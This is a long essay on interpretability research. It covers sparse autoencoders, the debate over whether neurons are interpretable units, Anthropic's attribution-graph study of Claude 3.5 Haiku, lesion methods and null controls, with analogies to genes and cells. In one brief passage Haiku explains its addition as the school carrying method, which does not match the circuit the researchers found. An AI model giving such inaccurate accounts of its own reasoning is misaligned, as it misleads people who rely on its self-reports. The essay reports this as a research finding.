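In the two-neuron example, a car produces activations of (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three feature directions can describe this with one item at strength 1, which adds a penalty of 0.1 to the loss if λ is 0.1. A dictionary of the neurons' own directions would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which adds a penalty of 0.137. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower with the three feature directions.

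The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, and the dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 items. Many items were much easier to describe than the neurons. One responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. Dictionaries of this kind became the usual replacement for neurons. In 2025, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence suggested networks encode features in superposition.

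But the loss only rewards a short and accurate description of the activations. It does not depend on how later layers use those activations, so the items may not be the units the network computes with.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that features often aren't basic units. In one, Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They inserted items from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these items captured information missing from the smaller dictionary, which was therefore incomplete. They also trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split many of the supposed units into parts. An item for Einstein, for instance, split into items that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

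Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Each dictionary had about 131,000 items, and only around 30 per cent of them appeared in both. Autoencoders trained with the loss above shared more items between runs than a newer type that fixes how many items can be active at once.

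This result may only mean that the network has far more features than either dictionary can hold, and that each run picks up a different sample. Still, if two microscopes showed mostly different cells in the same slice of leaf, a biologist would want to know what the microscopes were adding. Lewis Smith had earlier argued that a strong version of the feature hypothesis could be wrong, and he later wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title.

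### Cammarata's return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field should not have given up on neurons. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are units people can understand directly.

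Cammarata starts with the car circuit. If the network had stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, something in a later layer should read that combination back out, but nothing does. Cammarata had also never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. The Chinese technology journalist Gao Yunyi (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team thinks the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front fits this description as well as a dog does. InceptionV1's training data contains many more dogs than cars, so feature visualisation tended to drift towards pictures of dogs whatever the neuron was detecting.

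The team also revisited neuron 4e:55 and concluded that it detects a V shape. According to Gao, pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels have the opposite effect. This contradicts what Olah and Cammarata wrote in 2020. The flames and the spray are good evidence for the V shape because they contain neither animal faces nor cars. It is less obvious how the V shape explains the furry legs.

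The deepest layers of InceptionV1 had seemed the hardest to interpret, with almost no neurons that anyone could understand. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but they did not combine unrelated things. This is roughly what one would expect from comparing features to species.

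Gao describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each was interpretable, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Sparse autoencoder latents responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. However, the reduced layer is an early one, and early layers detect features, such as curves, that occur together in most photographs. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, so a layer that detects rare objects would have been a fairer test.

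Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. The estimates treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Earlier results were much lower. In 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14 on their rating scale, and an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

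Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what the essay calls recursive generalisation. As training goes on, a neuron extends its response to things that resemble what it already detects, then to things that resemble those. One neuron first responded to the sound "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain the sound.

This explanation could easily become too flexible, because enough steps can connect nearly any two things. Gao's account includes a chain from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, and another from the flowers to dogs in a flower field. If every such chain counts as one job, hardly any neuron will be polysemantic. The explanation is still testable, because the steps should appear in a particular order during training. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow in this way. The essay also notes that the percentages depend on how weak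 activations are handled and on what counts as "one thing".

### The replies

The essay attracted a lot of attention. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports less enthusiastic reactions from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far,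 and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because naming what a neuron does is a small part of explaining how billions of weights produce a behaviour, just as listing a cell's proteins doesn't explain how the cell works.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations each time the model ran, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. In an easy test, another model used only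 the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they sort a neuron's activity mainly by the computations it takes part in, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate it are. Two responses that look unrelated can then count as one if the network uses them in the same way. This seems a reasonable definition of a unit in a computing system, but it means that their results and those of 2023 measure slightly different things.

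inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the finding about weak activations holds for other models. Allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss, they measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Within a family of models, the share fell with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron has a clear description, an explanation of how a large model handles a single word may have to mention hundreds of thousands of them. This is a serious practical problem for neurons as units, though it doesn't contradict the 90 per cent estimate, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately.

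In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both when the text concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. A standard automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Someone who saw only the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, yet its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The comparison with pleiotropic genes would have suggested this kind of experiment in 2021, although nothing indicates that it inspired this study.

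Neurons are useful units for some practical tasks, though not the best for all of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed Goodfire's work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The same post recalls that interpretability was supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron's strongest responses to ordinary text could still miss a response that matters only in a rare one.

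### Why researchers left the neuron

The comparison with cells probably encouraged Olah and colleagues to assume that a network has a fundamental unit, but it did less to determine which unit. Their first claim already defined features as directions, of which single neurons are only one kind, so they could stop treating neurons as the unit without giving up the claim. Cammarata's essay uses at least as much biological language as *Zoom In*. Cammarata calls InceptionV1 a model organism and describes neurons that sprout offshoots like the branches of a tree, but argues for neurons over dictionaries. If the same framing fits both choices, it can't explain why researchers preferred one over the other.

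Researchers had good reason to look for a better unit than the neuron. Cammarata confirms that InceptionV1's original architecture produces messy deep layers even when someone retrains it today, and the language-model neurons of 2023 were hard to interpret in two separate projects. But this difficulty was only weak evidence that the network packs unrelated features into its neurons. In image models, that claim relied largely on one circuit.

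The tools used to study neurons seem to have made them look worse than they were. Feature visualisation drifted towards dogs, and descriptions based on inputs missed neurons like the one for John. Others were finding similar things, which is evidence that Goodfire's explanation isn't special pleading. Nine months before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using sparse autoencoders. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, but it doesn't show that neurons are the right unit, since two different units can give equally short descriptions.

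### How the gene survived without a single definition

Biologists worked for decades with a basic unit, the gene, that they could not define consistently. Geneticists in the early twentieth century treated it as the smallest unit that affects a trait, the smallest that can mutate, and the smallest that parents' chromosomes can exchange. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer used a region of a virus's DNA to test whether these units were the same.

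Benzer infected bacteria with pairs of mutant viruses. If a pair could grow where neither virus could grow alone, each was supplying a function that the other lacked, so their mutations were in different functional units. The region he studied had two units by this test. But each unit contained many sites where a mutation could occur, and recombination could separate mutations that lay very close together. Benzer called the unit of function the cistron, the unit of mutation the muton and the unit of recombination the recon. Most biologists kept saying "gene", usually for the functional unit.

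Defining a gene as a continuous stretch of DNA that specifies one protein also proved inadequate. In 1977, groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that some genes are split: the stretches of DNA that specify the protein are separated by others that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy. Cells can also join the remaining pieces in different ways, so a single gene, such as *DSCAM*, can produce more than one protein.

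The word "gene" remained useful because most research needs only one of its meanings. The philosopher Lenny Moss distinguishes the gene that predicts a trait from the gene that serves as a resource in development. A doctor who speaks of a gene for cystic fibrosis means a difference in DNA that predicts the disease. A molecular biologist who studies the same stretch of DNA wants to know which protein a cell makes from it and what the protein does. Moss thinks people go wrong when they combine the two meanings and imagine a piece of DNA that contains the trait.

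"Feature" may be splitting into several meanings, as "gene" did, though this comparison is an inference. A feature is supposed to be detectable by a probe, to change the model's behaviour when intervened on, and to be necessary for a sparse dictionary to reconstruct the activations. AxBench showed that a direction can do well at detection but badly at changing behaviour. Researchers could keep the word and say which test they mean, as with Benzer's three units.

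Two biologists who define a gene differently can still point to the same bases on the same chromosome and find out exactly where they disagree. Two teams using dictionaries may have no such common reference, because dictionary items change with the random starting point. Neurons do provide one. Cammarata's account of 4e:55 changed completely between 2020 and 2026, but both versions were about the same neuron.

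But anyone can look up that neuron, run the fireboat picture through it and see which account is right. That is a good reason to report results by neuron, even if many neurons turn out not to be clean.

### What cell theorists meant by a cell

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trace how features influence one another. They keep the comparison with cells, suggesting that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. In a footnote, they warn against taking this too literally, because cells are well defined, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

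Features still lack a precise definition, but cells once did too. Robert Hooke named cells in 1665 after looking at cork, where he saw only the walls that dead cells had left behind. In 1861 Max Schultze redefined the cell as a lump of living matter with a nucleus, with or without a wall. By then biologists had been arguing about cells for a generation, and cell theory had been productive throughout. The lack of a precise definition is therefore not a strong objection to features at this stage.

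The phrase "building block" is a bigger problem because it leaves out half of Schwann's second claim, that the cell is also a distinct entity with a life of its own. Virchow compared the body to a state whose citizens are cells, and in 1861 Ernst Brücke called cells "elementary organisms". These biologists thought cells could explain something about the body because cells were themselves alive.

Others denied that cells explained the body. Thomas Henry Huxley argued in 1853 that cells no more cause life than lines of shells on a beach cause the tide. Forty years later, the embryologist Charles Whitman argued that the whole organism shapes its development and may form the same structure from one cell or many.

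Features lack the independent life that Virchow and Brücke attributed to cells. A biologist can take a cell out of an animal and keep it alive in a dish, but a direction in activation space does nothing outside its network, because its effects depend entirely on the weights applied to it. In Hesse's terms, this difference belongs to the negative analogy, and it affects how researchers should look for units. A biologist can identify a cell by its boundary before knowing what it does, whereas identifying a feature requires finding out what the rest of the network does with it.

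## Microscopes, wiring diagrams and lesions: borrowed methods and what they prove

Biologists learned what cells do partly by looking through microscopes, tracing nerve fibres from one cell to the next, and damaging animals to see what stopped working. Interpretability researchers have borrowed versions of all three methods. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They compare their tools to a microscope and their diagrams to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of the brain.

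### The replacement model

Haiku is a transformer, the usual kind of language model. It works on text as a series of tokens and has two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and layers of neurons process the information at each position separately. Lindsey and colleagues considered the neurons too polysemantic to interpret, so they studied a "replacement model", which keeps the attention layers but swaps the neurons for other units.

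Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* how they built it. The new units are 30 million features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to produce a layer of neurons' output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. "Cross-layer" means that each feature can also contribute to the output of later layers. As in a sparse autoencoder, few features are active at once, on average about 235 for each token.

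The substitute is a rough copy. For Haiku, its normalised error in reproducing the neurons' output was 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original for half of their test prompts. They had left the easiest prompts out of the test set.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections. First, they run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. Second, they add error nodes to supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. If a layer should output 5 and the features give 4.2, the error node adds 0.8. The corrected copy produces exactly the same output as Haiku, but only because of these corrections. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the resulting diagram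 doesn't explain their values.

Fixing the attention patterns also simplifies the arithmetic, because each feature's input becomes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the prompt to the next token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically discards nine nodes in ten, and the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour.

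Hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers read examples of the text that activates each feature, label the feature, and group features that seem to do the same job. They group them by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed. The resulting diagram, a few labelled boxes joined by arrows, is the researchers' summary of part of the graph.

An attribution graph isn't much like a wiring diagram, because it covers only a single prompt. The diagram of the worm's 302 neurons records their connections whatever the worm is doing. The replacement model does have permanent weights between its features, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

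### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first arrive at Texas and then at the capital of Texas. The attribution graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Together these promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin in the graph.

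These findings describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something that wasn't a capital.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports its most convincing test on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The paper reran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. It then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

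If Texas is an intermediate step, replacing it with California should make the model answer Sacramento, and it did. That result is much better evidence than an arbitrary wrong answer would be, because there are countless ways to break a model and hardly any of them would produce Sacramento. Jacob and Monod's mutants were informative for a similar reason, since a broken transmitter and a broken receiver led to different predictions.

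The swap doesn't measure how much of the normal answer comes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably when the substitute wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for such substitutes fit less naturally into the circuit. But the stronger the intervention, the more the result reflects what researchers can make the network do rather than what it normally does.

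### Planning a rhyme

Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise, as a model that writes one token at a time could, by starting a plausible line and finding a rhyme when it reached the end.

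Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a line that ended in "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line, because they helped to activate features that introduce a comparison, as in "like a". This kind of intervention had an effect only at the line-break token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

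Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. Their measurements show that Haiku can represent a candidate for a line's last word before the line begins, and that this representation influences the words leading up to it. That rules out pure improvisation in these cases. But a person who plans usually also compares the options and drops one that isn't working. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model considers several possibilities. Their evidence is that features for two words were active at once and that changing those features changed the line, which doesn't show that the model compared the two words.

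"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The transcoder may lack features for the other words, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always choose the word in advance.

"Early selection of a rhyme" is a weaker claim that would fit the evidence equally well. The word "planning" suggests a further experiment: make the chosen word unusable halfway through the line and see whether the rest of the line changes. Interventions after the line break failed, which hints that it might not, at least through these features. A psychological word that leads to an experiment like this is useful, provided somebody runs the experiment before treating the word as a finding.

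### What "metacognitive" refers to

Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean thinking about one's own thinking, including knowing what one knows. Lindsey and colleagues report signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits in Haiku, based largely on questions about two people. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it answers that it can't find a definite record of this person.

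The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when someone asks the model a question. Features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named apparently random sports, including chess.

So they measured a default refusal that familiarity with a name switches off. A name can be familiar to Haiku even when the model can't answer the question correctly, as one of its mistakes shows. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

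Lindsey and colleagues put "metacognitive" in quotation marks and say it is unclear whether the mechanism involves anything deeper than a guess based on who the question is about. They also report that activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Still, people who repeat the word may well leave out the quotation marks. "A default refusal that familiar names switch off" is clumsier than "metacognitive", but it lets you predict that the model will go wrong when someone asks an obscure question about a famous person.

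The same study has an example of a model lacking self-knowledge. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that it ends in 5 because 6 + 9 does, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

### When to trust a microscope

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They defend this by saying that a microscope's usefulness ultimately depends on the discoveries it makes possible. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that a mechanism exists, because one well-tested case of a rhyme chosen early is enough, however many other poems the method couldn't explain. But the published examples are a poor basis for estimating how often Claude 3.5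 Haiku chooses rhymes early, since the method's limits determined which examples the researchers could choose.

Judging an instrument by its discoveries is also risky, because apparent discoveries can turn out to be artefacts. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes saw folded pockets of membrane inside bacteria. They named them mesosomes and proposed functions for them, such as helping the cell to divide. In the 1960s, mesosomes would have counted as evidence that the electron microscope was useful. But later work showed that the chemicals used to preserve the cells produced the pockets, which were absent from cells frozen very quickly.

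In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why we are right to believe what we see through a microscope. One of his reasons is that people can draw a labelled grid, shrink it until it is too small to see, and then find the same grid under the microscope. Another is that instruments relying on unrelated physical processes show the same structures. Similarly, interpretability researchers can test a method on artificial data whose features they chose, and they can check whether two quite different methods find the same thing.

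Interpretability researchers need such checks more than microscopists do because their instrument, unlike a lens, is trained to imitate what it examines. The transcoder learned from Haiku's own activations, so it was certain to resemble Haiku to some degree. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute the outputs in a different way and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

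A possible example is a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen. If each layer has its own transcoder, the graph contains a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder reduces a series of similar steps to one. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model contains the chain, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

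To measure the problem more generally, they made matching changes to the original model and to the corrected copy and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

Some failures are easy to see. In one multiple-choice question, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", but didn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. That apparently happens through the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

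Lindsey and colleagues want a microscope that lets them look at the network with as few assumptions as possible. Their method is more open-ended than a probe, which tests for a property the researcher has already thought of. But it assumes that only a few features matter at a time, and that people can group them sensibly by hand. The microscope metaphor makes these assumptions easy to forget, because we tend to think of a microscope as just making things bigger.

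### The radio and the microprocessor

The swap from Texas to California worked because the researchers had a definite idea of what the features did. Simply removing a part tells you much less. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made this point in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), using a story about biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

They buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which the field names the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that is also essential, though apparently not in every radio, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which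 of the two the radio needs. (They are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

The biologists end up with a complete list of the radio's components, their connections and the effects of removing them. With this they can repair the radio if a part has visibly burnt out, but probably not if a part is out of tune, because it looks the same as before and has the same connections. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a precise, quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuit diagrams. Interpretability researchers can already read the value of every weight, but they still lack the engineer's vocabulary of familiar modules, such as "amplifier", that would let them recognise what a group of parts is for.

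Lazebnik made up his story and could decide that the biologists would fail, but Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical chip. Engineers understand the 6502 completely. Jonas and Kording treated it as an animal with three behaviours, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

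For the lesion study, they forced each of the chip's 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Of these, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Nearly all the others made no difference.

Describing some of the 186 as Donkey Kong transistors would be misleading, because a transistor belongs to something like an adder, which any program can use. One game may need that adder before it shows its first picture, while another doesn't. The other methods were misleading in similar ways. For example, some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But neither these methods nor the complete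 wiring diagram that made Jonas and Kording's simulation possible explained how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out.

The test is a little unfair as a guide to neural networks, because the chip runs separate software and so nothing about its transistors could be specific to Donkey Kong. A trained network has no separate program, and some of its weights might well serve a single task. But even there, knowing that a task fails without a part doesn't tell you what the part does. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The Dallas and Oakland prompts come fairly close to this, since they differ only in the city.

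When removing part of a network has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, as with neuron G in the "is" or "are" network when F could do the job alone. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models in which many independent groups of components do exactly the same thing, and "self-repair", in which other components take over the function of one that researchers have switched off. Even where there is strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place, researchers can sometimes change that fact by editing a different place, so a successful edit may not reveal where the fact is stored.

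Suppressing a feature in the experiments on Haiku usually means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, not just to zero. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Setting the activation to 0 removes that contribution, but setting it to −3 makes the contribution −1.5, which is twice the change. Features are never negative when the model runs normally, so the experiment puts the network into an unnatural state.

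The results can look more meaningful than they are. In the problem 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Using the 9 twice would explain that answer, but it would also mean that suppressing the features for a final 9 should produce 92, from 6 + 6, and Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such number games "with a grain of salt".

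### ENCODE and the random genome

Researchers who find a pattern need to know how often their method would find one in material where there is nothing to discover. A null control tests the method on such material. Geneticists argued about the lack of a null control in 2012, when the ENCODE consortium published its catalogue of the human genome.

For decades, biologists had reasons to think that much of the genome does nothing useful. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* mentions early estimates of about 30,000 genes, far too few to fill the genome, and the discovery that a large fraction of it consists of repeated sequences. Many of these come from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that spread copies of themselves whether or not the organism benefits. The ENCODE project nevertheless assigned a "biochemical function" to 80 per cent of the genome, and news reports announced the end of junk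 DNA.

The figure depended on what counted as a function. *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders* reports that ENCODE combined 1,640 data sets with results from 147 cell types and found that most of the genome takes part in at least one event involving RNA or chromatin (DNA together with its packaging proteins) in at least one type of cell. A stretch of DNA could therefore count as functional if a single type of cell copied it into RNA, even if nothing used the RNA. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, critics soon called this definition extremely loose.

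In 2013 the computational biologist Sean Eddy proposed a control experiment, which was to put a million bases of random DNA into a human cell and run ENCODE's tests on it. Eddy expected plenty of activity, because the proteins that regulate genes bind to short sequences, which turn up by chance. A particular six-base sequence has a 1 in 4⁶, or 1 in 4,096, chance of starting at any given position, so a million random bases would contain about 244 copies on each strand. If random DNA often passes ENCODE's tests, passing them can't be good evidence of a useful function.

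Leading members of ENCODE replied in 2014 by distinguishing three kinds of evidence for function: biochemical activity, preservation by evolution, and the effects of mutations. They argued that each misses some functional DNA, so there is no single correct percentage. They accepted that weak biochemical activity may be noise, and said that their detailed maps mattered more than any estimate of the total. They defended the maps well, but gave up most of what had made the 80 per cent figure exciting.

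In 2024, Brendan Camellato, Jef Boeke and colleagues ran a test close to Eddy's. They reversed the order of about 100,000 bases of human DNA, which destroys the signals evolution produced but keeps the proportions of bases. Yeast cells copied the reversed DNA into RNA at many points, but in mouse stem cells it was almost completely inactive. So Eddy's worry holds for yeast, but activity in a mammal's cells may be less of an accident than he expected. Results from one sequence in one type of mouse cell aren't enough to draw a conclusion about the whole human genome.

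The critic Ford Doolittle connects the dispute with the machine metaphor. In an interview, *The Philosophical Approach*, he contrasts the view of organisms as "noisy creatures" with the view of them as "finely honed machines", which he thinks is false but informs much of genomics. Someone who thinks of the genome as a well-made machine will naturally ask what function each part has, and may not consider that some parts might have none.

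### Random networks

Interpretability researchers can run Eddy's kind of control much more easily, because they can randomise a whole network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pythia family of language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and asked whether the features still seemed meaningful.

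The scoring worked much like Tigges and colleagues' tests of neuron descriptions. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether other examples had the right words highlighted. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, features from the trained and randomised versions got similar scores. Heap and colleagues also made a version in which a word received a new random set of numbers each time it appeared. Features from this version scored close to chance, so the test could produce low scores.

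A random network can still preserve structure from its input. The layer in the earlier example stored cat, car and tree as three directions in two neurons. If you multiply its activations by a random matrix, each direction changes, but there are still three of them, and a picture of a cat still produces the cat direction. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already in the text, and may even increase it. An autoencoder trained on such a network could therefore be describing real structure that training didn't create.

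The features in the random networks, however, tended to respond to a single token or a few, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as you would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a good average score isn't evidence of a learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Other controls have been more favourable. Bricken and colleagues' scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and a study of chess-playing models found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' results, the gap between trained and random models was wider for small models than for large ones.

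In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. In a test of editing what the model knows, they scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

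The third version did best on several measures, but calling it random is somewhat misleading. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the main model, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore move directions far enough to find something real. The versions with completely fixed parts are a cleaner control, and they also remained competitive.

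Korznikov and colleagues also ran the equivalent of Hacking's grid. They invented 3,200 features, packed them into 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the data. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types recovered almost none of them, although they accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type recovered 43 per cent and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. A method can therefore reproduce the data fairly well without finding the features that generated it. But the fourth type's success shows that the features can be recovered, at least when they are equally common.

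### More than one explanation

In a famous null control from neuroscience, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a common analysis. Of the 8,064 small volumes they tested, 16 appeared to respond. Their threshold should give about one false alarm per thousand tests, so around eight were likely by chance. When they corrected for the number of tests, the apparent activity disappeared.

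In December 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues borrowed the salmon example for *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against definite alternatives, such as a random network.

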